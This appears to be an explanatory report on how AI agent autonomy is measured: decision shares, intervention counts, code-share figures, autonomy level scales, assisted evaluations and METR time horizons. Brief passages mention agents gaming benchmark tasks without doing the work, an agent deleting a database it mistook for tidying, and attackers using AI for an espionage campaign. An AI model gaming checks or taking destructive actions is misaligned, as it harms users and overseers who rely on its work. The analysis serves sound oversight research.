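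An AI classifier lists the meaningful decisions in each session. It labels each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run), then attributes it to Claude or the user. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. In the reporting-software job, the user's choice between two fixes would count as planning, and the agent's choice of commands as execution.

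The study also counts the actions Claude takes after each message from the user. A typical session had about four turns, averaging around ten actions each. Where users made over 80% of the execution decisions, Claude took about eight actions per turn. Where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions, it took about 16. Actions per turn therefore partly reflect who makes the decisions, but a difference of eight actions would be hard to interpret without the record of those decisions.

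Claude did more work per message for people who knew more about the task. It took about five actions per message for users the classifier rated as novices and 12 for those rated as experts. Much of this gap comes from differences in the kind of work, its value, the model and other factors. After adjusting for these, the researchers found 9% more actions for each step up their five-point expertise scale, which compounds to about 41% from novice to expert.

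Expert sessions also succeeded more often. Only 15% of novice sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28–33% of sessions at the intermediate level or above. The agent worked more independently in sessions where the user was more knowledgeable. However, the classifier judged expertise from the same transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly may have made its user look less expert.

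The study excludes "headless" sessions, in which a user or a program gives Claude Code a single prompt and no conversation follows. This use, much of it in automated pipelines, is a substantial share of Claude Code's activity and probably includes much of the work in which people are least involved.

### Could people leave agents alone more?

The February study concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap Anthropic calls a "deployment overhang". This conclusion is based partly on a comparison with METR's tests. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while 99.9% of turns in Claude Code ended within about 42 minutes.

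Anthropic warns against comparing these figures directly, because the five hours measure how long a person would take and the 42 minutes measure how long Claude runs. In a 42-minute turn, Claude could complete a task that would take a person five hours, as the reporting-software job illustrates. METR's tests also involve no human interaction or real consequences, whereas in practice Claude pauses to ask questions and users interrupt it.

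If an agent succeeds at only 50% of five-hour tasks, its users have good reason to assign smaller tasks or check the work along the way. Short turns may also reflect small requests rather than caution. Some people do make much larger requests. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026 about a quarter of sampled individual Codex users had made at least one request that an AI model judged would take a person over eight hours.

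Anthropic also points out that the longest turns grew steadily and did not jump when it released new models, as they might have if capability alone determined their length. This suggests that users' habits and changes to the product also matter. It is weaker evidence that models have unused capability, because people may take weeks to try a new model on harder work, which would make a sudden improvement look gradual.

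Anthropic's internal data provide more direct support. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Anthropic was also releasing new models and improving the product over the same months, so staff may have stepped in less because the agents got better, which would not show that the earlier agents could have worked with less help.

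*Wink* (2026) describes a system that helps a coding agent recover from its misbehaviour. In an A/B test, where some users get a new version of a product while others keep the old one, engineers' interventions per session fell by 4.2%. This is far smaller than the 39% fall at Anthropic, but the A/B test makes it easier to attribute to the change in the agent.

An agent can finish a task without intervention and still produce work that isn't good enough to use. *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project can accept or reject. Copilot wrote them after developers assigned it a task. In 58% of cases, nobody intervened by asking Copilot for further work. Projects accepted 62% of those requests, compared with 78% of the ones where somebody had intervened. The interventions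 may not have caused the difference, since developers may have ignored proposals they didn't want and intervened in those worth saving. Developers also added their own changes to many of the accepted requests that had no interventions. Only about 22% of all the requests were accepted with neither an intervention nor a human contribution to the code.

Security is another concern. Baumann and colleagues used an automated scanner to look for vulnerabilities in the code that developers kept. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the code, and 0.15 where people and agents had shared the writing. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the result gives little support to the idea that people could leave the coding to agents without making the code less secure.

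A stronger test of the overhang would randomly assign users to looser or tighter permissions and compare the quality of their finished work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, but these customers chose to adopt it, and the figure does not measure how many of the pull requests were worth accepting.

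## The share of the work done by the agent

A contribution ratio measures how work is divided between a person and an agent, whereas intervention counts and usage logs record how often people step in. Companies like to publish these ratios as percentages because they are easy to quote, but the percentage for the same job can vary greatly depending on whether the work is measured in steps, hours, dollars or lines of code.

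### Two ratios based on steps

The simplest contribution ratio is the step share:

step share = agent's steps ÷ all steps

In the reporting-software job, the agent took 47 of the 50 steps, so its step share is 94%. Approvals, answers and interruptions don't affect the share, which would still be 94% if the person had answered twenty questions instead of two.

The Autonomy Index does take these acts into account. AlShikh and colleagues introduced it in November 2025, in a white paper from the AI company Writer, as one of eleven measures for businesses that are choosing agents:

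Autonomy Index = 1 − (human interventions ÷ total steps)

AlShikh and colleagues give the example of a financial audit of 50 steps with 5 interventions, which scores 1 − 5/50 = 90%. For the reporting-software job, the index is 1 − 6/50 = 88% without the approvals and 1 − 10/50 = 80% with them. The 80% figure is closer to their rule, because they log required approvals as interventions. But their three categories of intervention don't clearly cover steps that a person does by hand. If the three such steps in this job aren't counted as interventions, the index is 1 − 7/50 = 86%.

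The formula also differs from its accompanying definition, "the proportion of task steps completed without human intervention". Suppose the two answers and four approvals all came during a single step. People would then have intervened in five steps (that one, the interrupted one and the three done by hand), so the index would be 90% by the definition. It would be 80% by the formula, which counts all ten interventions. The formula can also give a negative score, since an agent that needed 12 approvals in a ten-step task would score −20%.

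Neither ratio depends on whether the agent succeeded. An agent that worked alone and delivered a table of wrong totals would score 100% on both but get no credit under TCR@0. AlShikh and colleagues report the success rate separately, so quoting the index alone leaves it out.

### How step size changes the result

Suppose 40 of the agent's 47 steps were routine, such as opening files and running tests, and the company's software logs them in groups of ten. Those 40 steps become 4, so the agent has 11 steps and the whole job has 14. A more detailed log might instead record each routine step as ten smaller ones.

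| How the log records the 40 routine steps | All steps | Step share | Index without approvals | Index with approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As 4 steps | 14 | 11/14 = 79% | 1 − 6/14 = 57% | 1 − 10/14 = 29% |
| As 40 steps | 50 | 47/50 = 94% | 1 − 6/50 = 88% | 1 − 10/50 = 80% |
| As 400 steps | 410 | 407/410 = 99% | 1 − 6/410 = 99% | 1 − 10/410 = 98% |

The agent did the same things, and the person helped in the same places. The index changes more than the step share because a coarser log reduces the index's divisor but not the number of interventions.

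Inefficiency can raise the index in the same way. If the agent had tried a broken command ten more times before finding one that worked, the log would have 60 steps, and the index without approvals would rise from 88% to 90%.

Step size also affects the average index that AlShikh and colleagues calculate over many tasks. They give tasks of up to 5 steps a weight of 1, tasks of 6 to 15 steps a weight of 1.5, and longer tasks a weight of 2. The reporting-software job is a long task in the 50-step log but a medium one in the 14-step log, so the coarser log would lower both its score and its influence on the average. The white paper proposes having independent reviewers divide every task into steps using the same rubric. This makes scores comparable within one study, but not between two companies that use different rubrics.

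### Scores from simulated tasks

The white paper reports average index scores of 0.85 to 0.93 for four agent designs on simulated work in healthcare, finance, marketing, law and customer service. AlShikh and colleagues tested no real agents, so the scores only show how the formula behaves on made-up data. They generated 3,000 task results at random from distributions whose averages and spreads they chose using published research and expert advice, then adjusted the results for how difficult they assumed each field to be. For example, they assumed an average index of 0.85 for an agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, and the simulation produced 0.89.

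The white paper nevertheless offers explanations for some of the differences. The design that relies most on tools had the lowest index, 0.85, and the authors suggest that its tools may fail more often and need human correction. But in a simulation, the difference can come only from the chosen parameters and random noise. The authors acknowledge that the framework needs testing with real agents and human evaluators.

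### Weighting by time, cost or consequence

Both ratios give opening a file the same weight as deploying a fix. One remedy is to weight each step by how long it took. If the person's three steps took 20 minutes and the agent worked for 40, the agent's share of the time is 40/60, or 67%. But speed distorts this figure, as it does interventions per hour. If the agent did the same work twice as fast, its share would fall to 50%.

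Weighting each step by the time it would take a human keeps the agent's speed from affecting its measured share of the work. If a contractor would need 5 hours for the whole job, and the steps done by the person account for 30 minutes of that, the agent did 90% of the job however fast it ran. But someone has to estimate how long each step would take a human.

The meaning of a published figure depends on which kind of time it uses. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour in November 2026, which is an agent share of 5.7/6.7, or 85%. If an agent workday means a day of running time, the share would rise whenever staff ran more agents in parallel, whether or not the agents achieved more. If it means work that would take a person a day, the share is a better measure of output.

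An agent's share of the cost can be a misleading measure of its share of the work. For a separate measure of business value, AlShikh and colleagues price each human intervention at $5, each call to an outside service at one cent, and each token (a short piece of text that a model reads or writes) at $0.00002. At those prices, the ten interventions in the reporting-software job cost $50. If each of the agent's steps made one call and the job used 100,000 tokens, the agent cost $2.47, or about 5% of the total. By this measure the agent contributed very little, but only because it was cheap. In contrast, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some leading researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. Those agents would account for a high share of the cost even on a day when they produced nothing useful.

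Costs may be more informative for a whole company or industry. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the capital share of spending on AI research and development, which is the part spent on things like computing rather than labour. This share should rise if agents take over researchers' work. It could also rise because a company trained a larger model or chips became more expensive, so a rise alone doesn't establish that agents are doing more of the work.

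The last option is to count only consequential decisions, as the mandatory intervention rate does. In the reporting-software job, the agent made at most half of these decisions without a person's consent, although it took 94% of the steps. Evaluators may disagree about which decisions are consequential, but once they have settled on a list, logging file reads in groups of ten doesn't change the figure. For a company that wants to know how much it is trusting an agent, this seems a better measure than a count of all steps.

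### A logarithmic measure of autonomy

Rajah, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligence Impact Quotient (IIQ)*, abandon percentages. They want to score how far an organisation's staff have made AI part of their work, and they multiply six factors: the volume of AI output, how often a person uses AI, how recently, the person's seniority, the complexity of the tasks, and autonomy. The autonomy factor is

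autonomy multiplier = 1 + γ ln(1 + U)

U is the total amount of autonomous activity in a period. Each job adds to U a weighted sum of the number of steps the agent took without user intervention and the hours it was actively running. The constant γ sets how much autonomy affects the overall score.

The paper's illustrative values are 0.18 per step, 1.6 per hour and 0.18 for γ. If all 47 of the agent's steps in the reporting-software job qualify, U is 0.18 × 47 + 1.6 × 2/3, or about 9.5, and the multiplier is 1.42. A job with twice as many steps and twice the running time would have a multiplier of only 1.54. The formula uses a logarithm so that a single 20-hour run cannot dominate somebody's score.

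The logarithm reduces the effect of step size but doesn't remove it. With the coarser log, in which the agent took 11 steps, the multiplier is 1.25. The formula also has no term for the person's share of the work. If a colleague did another hundred steps by hand, the multiplier would stay the same.

Rajah and colleagues discount repeated work to stop people from raising their scores by repeatedly submitting the same request. If the agent later made a repair that was 80% similar to the first, the multiplier for that job would be 1.19 instead of 1.42, even though the agent would be working just as independently. The multiplier is therefore better understood as measuring how much new work people hand to agents.

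Autonomy also affects the final score less than seniority, which gives a chief executive a multiplier of 7 and a junior employee 1. The junior employee would need about 27 jobs like the software repair in one period, all of them new, to reach an autonomy multiplier of even 2. The authors have tried the quotient only on synthetic users and describe the parameters as illustrative. They recommend it mainly for tracking changes within an organisation that keeps its scoring rules fixed.

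### Shares of code

Software companies can measure the agent's share of the work by counting code, which avoids the need to define a step. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approved it. A year earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, put the share at 20–30% in some of the company's code repositories. *Agentic process evidence* (2026), which quotes both, warns that "these are not the same measurements". By November 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. The payments company Stripe gives a count instead of a share. Its agents produce over 1,300 merged pull requests a week that contain no human-written code, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming.

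An agent's share of code can rise without people doing any less work. If a programmer writes 100 lines a week and an agent's weekly output grows from 100 lines to 900, the agent's share rises from 50% to 90% while the programmer's work stays the same. Code volumes have grown quickly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that regular contributors to open-source AI research projects submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024.

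The agent's share of the code also leaves out the work of checking it, so the share would not change if reviewers stopped reading the code altogether. In the same projects, human review became less common as the evidence of automation increased. For the contributors the researchers call "fleet operators", fewer than 30% of pull requests had a formal review by another person. However, the gap in review rates between pull requests with and without evidence of AI use disappeared when the researchers weighted by contributor.

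Researchers outside a company face the further problem of finding out which code came from an agent. *Comprehension Audits* found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its period, but programmers can use AI without leaving a trace. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) tested how much such choices matter by examining who later modifies code that agents have written. For code by Devin, a coding agent that the study classes as fully autonomous, the results were:

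| What the study counted | Share made by agents | Share made by people |
|---|---|---|
| Modifications to the code | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| Follow-up pull requests | 25.5% | 74.5% |

Shorter time windows raised the agents' share of modifications to Devin's code, because Devin tends to revise its own work soon after a project accepts it. The human share of modifications to all agent-written code fell from 87.7% to 83.7% when the count included agents that programmers credited as co-authors in the notes attached to changes.

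### Google's 88%

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt. These measure different things, since a change written by AI still counts toward the 88% if a person was involved at all.

Suppose a company makes 100 changes of 100 lines each. An agent handles 12 of them alone. In each of the other 88, the agent writes 72 lines and a person writes 28. The agent has written about 75% of the code, and people have contributed to 88% of the changes. If the people had only given directions and the agent had written every line, its share of the code would be 100%, but people would still have contributed to 88% of the changes.

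The 88% figure gives equal weight to a one-line instruction and a week of joint design. It also depends on what "steer" covers. If approving a change counted as steering, the figure would presumably be close to 100%, since Pichai says that engineers approve the AI-generated code. So people probably reviewed the other 12% of changes too, and the figure doesn't show how large or difficult those changes were.

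The 88% is still a more useful measure of independence than the share of code, because it at least counts human involvement. It also fits better with the company's wider assessment. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research and development while humans remain involved, and that the whole process has not accelerated significantly. Writing code is only one part of that process, and a company can automate most of its coding while people continue to decide what to build.

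*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports a similar gap at Anthropic. AI's share of the company's approved code had passed 80% by May 2026. The proportion of R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was 1% in March and 26% in August. This proportion is much lower because it covers more than code and sets a stricter condition. It also grew much faster, so the share of code would have been a poor guide to its growth.

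### An AI-run espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic published a report on an espionage campaign in which the attackers used AI to do much of the work. It described the AI's part as a percentage of the work and the human part as a handful of decision points. Such a percentage could refer to the number of actions, the hours of work, or the stages of the attack, and each would give a different result.

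Readers can't tell which one it was from the number of human decisions, because five decisions would make up 10% of a record with 50 steps but 0.1% of one with 5,000. The wording also doesn't specify whether the work includes what people did before the attack, such as choosing the targets and building the software that ran the agent. If it does, the AI's share would be smaller.

The decision points are arguably the more informative half of the statement because they indicate where the attackers kept control. But their number, like any count of interventions, doesn't show how important each one was.

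### Removing the human steps

Running a job again without human help can also show how much the person's steps mattered, which the step share doesn't measure. In the reporting-software repair, the agent took 94% of the steps and the person took 6%. If the agent chooses a sound fix and finishes the repair alone on the second run, the person's steps were dispensable. If the repair fails because the agent has no access to the settings file, they were essential.

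Evaluators can also remove one human step at a time. If the agent manages everything except the settings file, the company could consider giving it access to that file. If it picks a fix that passes the tests but later corrupts the monthly reports, the company has reason to keep a person in charge of choosing fixes. These trials need to run on a copy of the software, because an unsupervised failure in the real system could be expensive.

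Records of ordinary work are an easier but weaker substitute, since people may step in when the agent doesn't need help. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI found agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. Results varied widely between kinds of work. Agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model.

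Removing steps does not produce a new percentage to replace the old one. The repair might fail without the person's edit to the settings file, but it would also fail without the agent's diagnosis of the fault. In that case, the whole result depends on each contribution, and shares that add up to 100% cannot express that.

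## Levels of autonomy and how an agent is assigned one

A level of autonomy describes how much control an agent has over a task relative to its user. The agent's share of the steps doesn't measure this, because a person who takes 6% of the steps may be directing the whole job or only tidying up at the end. Researchers have proposed several scales of autonomy, and the same agent can rank near the top of one and near the bottom of another.

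### Underwater robots and self-driving cars

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published the best-known early scale in 1978, in a study of people operating underwater robots remotely. It has ten levels. At level 1 a person does everything, and at level 10 the machine does the whole task without help or direction. Critics later objected that on a single scale every gain in automation counts as a loss of human control, when a good design can sometimes increase both.

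The driving levels are a more direct model for today's agent scales. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard, defines six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). It assigns them by the roles a system's design gives the driver and the car, regardless of what either does on the road. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control, a level 1 feature, still has the role of driver. The level applies to the feature in use, so the same car can operate at different levels during one journey.

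### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues also define their levels by role. Their scale for AI agents has five, each named after what the user does:

| Level | User's role | What the user does | Controls the agent must offer | Examples (June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for particular subtasks | User-managed planning; the agent acts only when the user invokes it or approves | Microsoft Copilot |
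| L2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can edit the agent's work or take over at any time | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress | OpenAI's Operator |
| L3 | Consultant | Gives expertise, preferences and feedback, and requests changes instead of making them | Ways to collect detailed feedback | Gemini Deep Research |
| L4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions, supplies passwords and resolves problems the agent can't | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | Devin, Manus |
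| L5 | Observer | Reads the activity log, and can only shut the agent down | Emergency off switch | The AI Scientist |

To show that the levels don't depend on the agent's abilities, Feng and colleagues take one model with one set of tools and give it the same request at every level. The request comes from a user who wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

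At L1, the user decides to read some reports before looking for data. The agent suggests search queries and summarises a report when asked. At L2, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, giving the agent the reading but keeping the data analysis. At L3, the user can't edit the plan but can tell the agent to leave the data analysis until later, and the agent rewrites the plan.

The L4 agent shows its plan only to inform the user. It picks its own datasets and returns to the user when an analysis tool requires an access key. It also asks the user to confirm a report format it has already chosen, whereas an L3 agent might ask what the report needs to do. The L5 agent delivers a finished report without asking the user anything.

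L1 and L4 are near opposite ends of this scale, but agents at both levels may propose an action and wait for permission. The levels differ in who makes the plan, so counting interventions can't establish an agent's level.

A higher level isn't necessarily better. Feng and colleagues recommend L1 for high-stakes work that needs expertise, and L4 for work with many minor decisions. They think the risks of L5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. It may be justified, though, in a closed simulation or where the material is so complex that a user would introduce errors.

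### Where the scales disagree

Lassiter and Bent collect three other scales alongside this one:

- Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the driving levels. Their scale runs from A.0, where the system can act only as a person dictates, through a single automated task (A.1), a range of tasks under constant human readiness to take over (A.2), most tasks with human input on critical decisions (A.3) and all tasks in certain circumstances (A.4), to all tasks without oversight (A.5).
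- Morris and colleagues (2023) rank the AI's role, from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally fully autonomous agent.
- The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has four ranks. A person acts on the system's recommendations, approves its actions, can step in to stop it, or has no involvement.

The same word can refer to different arrangements. Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for their second level, where the AI contributes only when a person calls on it. At Feng and colleagues' third level, the "consultant" is the user, whom the agent asks for advice while doing most of the work. A company that advertised a "consultant-level" agent could mean either.

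The scales differ more in how they treat approval. An agent might plan and carry out a long job alone, stopping only for approval of consequential actions. Feng and colleagues would place it at L4, the second-highest of their five levels. On the OECD scale, it would rank at "low-action autonomy", the second-lowest of four levels, for the actions that need approval.

The scales also differ in what counts as part of the task. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rank AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, at A.3, partly because people have to start and end its games and deal with technical problems. But nobody directs its moves during a game, so if the task is to play one game, L5 seems the closest match on the user-role scale.

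Some fields have their own scales. Li and colleagues rank chemistry agents by the outermost loop of action and feedback that they can close without mandatory human intervention. L1 agents assist people or follow fixed workflows, L2 agents revise their work after computations, L3 agents do so after physical experiments, and L4 agents pursue a research agenda. An agent that designs and simulates molecules alone but needs approval before every laboratory experiment would be at L2. The same agent would be at L4 on Feng and colleagues' scale if approval is all it needs from people.

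### The software repair on two scales

In the reporting-software job, the person's approvals fit the role of approver on Feng and colleagues' scale, and the choice between two fixes fits the role of consultant. But the person also edited a settings file and put the fix into service, which fits the role of collaborator, so L2 best describes the job as a whole. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the job is at A.3 because the agent did most of the work independently and relied on a person for critical decisions.

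Now suppose the company lets the agent choose the fix, edit the settings and deploy the result, but only if somebody approves each action. The agent moves up two levels to L4, even though its model hasn't changed. It arguably stays at A.3, because it still relies on people for critical decisions.

However, the log is only a clue to the agent's design. An L2 agent might finish an easier job without the user doing any of the work, just as an inattentive driver can leave everything to the cruise control.

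### Assisted evaluation

To assign levels by testing, Feng and colleagues propose what they call an assisted evaluation. The agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks with a standby user, who may be a person or another AI, and the evaluator looks for the least help with which the agent reaches a success threshold, T. The procedure has three stages:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, its level is L5.
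2. If it falls short, the standby user gives the kind of help typical of L4, such as approvals and rejections, and keeps a record of it. If that isn't enough, the next round adds L3 help, and so on down the scale.
3. Once the agent reaches T, the evaluator compares the record of the user's involvement with the descriptions of the levels and assigns the one that fits.

Take an invented test of 20 tasks with T set at 80%:

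| Round | Help available | Tasks completed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 11 | 55% |
| 2 | Approvals, passwords and help with blockers (L4) | 14 | 70% |
| 3 | The same, plus advice and feedback (L3) | 17 | 85% |

The agent first passes in the third round, so its level is L3. With the threshold T at 70%, the agent would have been assigned L4, and with T at 90%, it would have needed a fourth round. Because the level depends on T, it means little unless T is given with it.

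Identifying an agent as L1 this way takes five rounds. To save money, the evaluator can start at the agent's probable level, then give less help if it passes or more if it fails. In this example, starting at L3 would take two rounds, a pass at L3 and a failure at L4.

Feng and colleagues' wording could mean that the agent must reach T across the whole benchmark, as here, or on every task, in which case one hard task could lower its level. Chance can also affect the result. The agent completed three more tasks in the third round than in the second, but it might have completed one or two of them on a second attempt without any advice. Repeating each round several times would help separate the effect of advice from luck.

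The result also depends on the standby user, since an agent may complete a task with an expert's advice but not with a novice's. Using an AI as the standby user makes each round cheaper and easier to repeat, but the AI may not behave as a person would. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concluded that simulated users are unreliable proxies for human users, based on tests with τ-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from retail and airline customers.

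Nobody appears to have published a full assisted evaluation. Feng and colleagues describe theirs as a sketch and report no trials. The closest work is Wu and colleagues' comparison of agents with and without human help, but they were measuring the benefit of collaboration, not assigning levels. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* assigns an autonomy score from the record of one finished conversation. A score of 2 means the user repeatedly had to steer the core of the work, and a 4 means the agent completed it with limited steering. Scoring a finished conversation takes much less work than rerunning every task, but it can't show whether the agent would have succeeded with less help.

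### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues want evaluations like this to support "autonomy certificates", digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. An outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, would then run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

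Other developers could use certificates to choose agents that work well together. In a system of only L1 agents, for example, every agent would be waiting for instructions. Certificates could also direct safety tests to the right component, such as long-term planning in an L5 agent or the decision to consult the user in an L3 agent. The developer would have to renew the certificate whenever the agent got a new tool or environment, because either could change how it deals with its user.

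Under US federal guidance from 2016, carmakers determined the automation level of their own vehicles using the SAE definitions, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. The safety regulator reviewed these designations and told manufacturers if it disagreed. Feng and colleagues' proposal is stricter because an AI developer would need an outside body's agreement to get a certificate.

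A certificate would rate an agent's autonomy, not its safety. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money by itself with an L4 agent that can do so after a single approval. The L5 agent may look more dangerous in a test without users, but the two pose similar risks if someone readily gives the approval.

### Autonomy as the most complex task an agent can finish

Wang and colleagues express their capability-based definition of autonomy as a formula. If SR(k) is the agent's success rate on tasks of complexity k, and H is the required success rate,

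autonomy = max {k | SR(k) ≥ H}

A time horizon is a similar capability threshold that uses human time in place of complexity.

The researchers group an agent's actions into a hierarchy of steps. Each step counts as a task, and its complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains. For example, editing the look of a presentation has a complexity of 2 if it consists of adjusting the title fonts and changing the colour theme. This measure leaves out how the parts of a task depend on each other and how much the situation changes during the task, both of which can make work harder.

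The formula can give odd results when success doesn't fall steadily. Suppose an agent has these success rates:

| Complexity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 90% | 84% | 76% | 82% | 60% |

With H at 80%, the agent's autonomy level is 5, even though it misses the threshold at level 4. With H at 85%, its level is 2. The dip at level 4 could be due to chance if that group had few tasks, which is why the paper's definition in words also requires statistical confidence.

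Wang and colleagues checked their scale by asking a language model whether tasks at one level were more complex than tasks at the level below. The answer was yes in 82.6% of comparisons, which generally supports the ordering. But about one comparison in six went against it, so a one-level difference between two agents may not mean much.

The measure was then applied to available records of agents' work on 43 benchmarks. Outside computing, business and office work, few or no tasks had a complexity above 6, so in most fields the data couldn't show how agents handle more complex work. Software engineering was among agents' best fields, but even there success fell sharply as complexity rose. Agents showed more autonomy in design tasks.

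Agents did best on self-contained activities, such as processing information and producing output. They struggled to find information and to coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. On the few coding benchmarks that allowed a fair comparison, the OpenHands scaffold did better than SWE-agent, and Claude models did better than GPT models, mainly on tasks of medium complexity. Newer models have appeared since the paper came out in March 2026, so these rankings may no longer hold.

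The curves of success against complexity can help a user decide when to divide a programming task. If an agent is unlikely to reach 80% success on the whole task, the user can divide it into simpler parts on which the agent does reach 80%. The user then has to combine the parts, so the agent does less of the job alone.

### A design choice or a measured property?

Feng and colleagues' example of one agent at five levels strongly supports the view that developers choose an agent's level. Wang and colleagues' measure would presumably give all five versions the same score, since it is based on what the agent could finish alone. Morris and colleagues take a position in between, linking higher levels of autonomy to advances in capability.

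But developers can't choose how well an agent works at a given level, and the agent may not behave as they intended. An L4 agent has to recognise a consequential action before it can ask for approval, and Feng and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. If the agent deletes a customer database because it mistakes the deletion for routine tidying, the user has no chance to act as approver. So someone has to test the agent even when the developer chose its level, which is why the certificate scheme includes private tests.

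The level that assisted evaluation assigns depends on both an agent's design and its capability, and doesn't show which was responsible. A better model could raise an agent from L3 to L4 with no change in its design. An agent designed to wait for approval would stall in the first round, even on a task it could easily finish. The meaning of L5 also changes, from an agent the user has no way to help to one that can succeed without help.

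Autonomy ratings are clearer when the level describes permission and capability is reported separately. In the invented test, the agent completed 70% of tasks with L4 help and 85% with L3 help. From those two figures, a company could see what it gains by having someone available to give advice, which it couldn't learn from the label "L3" or a single success rate.

Some researchers doubt that levels are useful even to designers. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automated systems, question whether such frameworks have much predictive value. For AI agents, one test would be whether agents at the same level make similar demands on their users or fail in similar ways. If they don't, the level is still a convenient label for a product's controls, but a poor basis for deciding how many people should supervise the product.

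### Why ranks cannot be averaged

The levels are ordered, but the steps between them are not necessarily equal in size. Moving from L1 to L2 lets the agent share in the planning, while moving from L4 to L5 removes every way for the user to intervene except the off switch.

Averaging autonomy levels can make very different agents look the same. If one agent does half its jobs at L1 and half at L5, and another does all its jobs at L3, both average 3, even though the first agent's user cannot correct it in half its jobs and the second agent always consults its user. The average also depends on how the levels are numbered. If the top level were numbered 10 instead of 5, the order of the levels would be unchanged, but the first agent's average would rise to 5.5 while the second's stayed at 3. A company can avoid both problems by reporting the share of jobs at each level.

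Two agents at the same autonomy level may differ greatly in what they can affect. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place both AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools at A.3 for autonomy, but they rate AlphaGo E.1 and Claude E.3 on a separate scale for impact on the world. Adding tools or memory can change an agent's ratings even when the underlying model stays the same.

An agent's level also varies by task. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent may fully automate a small programming exercise but only assist with preparing a lecture on algorithms. The level can vary within a single job too. In the software repair, the agent ran tests alone, needed approval for some actions and left the settings file to a person. Calling it an "L2 agent" would understate its independence in testing, and calling it an "L4 agent" would suggest that it could change the settings with approval.

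## Measuring how long tasks take people

Unlike a level of autonomy, a time horizon is expressed in hours and minutes, which come from timing people. METR introduced this measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR's researchers timed skilled professionals on a collection of tasks and ran agents on the same tasks. They then used a curve of each agent's success against human time to find its horizon.

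The method uses the time a task takes people as a measure of its difficulty. Item response theory, the usual statistical approach to tests, instead infers a question's difficulty from how test-takers do on it, so it measures ability in units with no outside meaning. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, identify the link to an outside scale as METR's key idea. This link makes the results easy to understand, and one agent's score doesn't depend on how other agents did. But any error in the human times carries over into the time horizons.

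### The task suite

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. A note on the method's assumptions by METR (2026) gives the number from each source:

| Source | Tasks | Human time | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (software atomic actions) | 66 | Seconds | Single steps, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST | 157 | About a minute to 30 hours | Software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning |
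| RE-Bench | 5 | 8 hours | Open-ended machine-learning research |

The first version had 170 tasks. METR added 73 from HCAST, removed 15 and revised 53. It generally removed or revised tasks because the description was confusing, the scoring was faulty or an agent could easily score well without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

One of the shorter HCAST tasks, finding and fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, takes people nine minutes. Another takes eight hours and involves speeding up a Python program that tests trades on past data. The goal is to make it run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics processor, while keeping all its functions. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critical essay, mentions a longer task that involves writing payment-processing code and has a recorded human time of 23 hours 37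 minutes.

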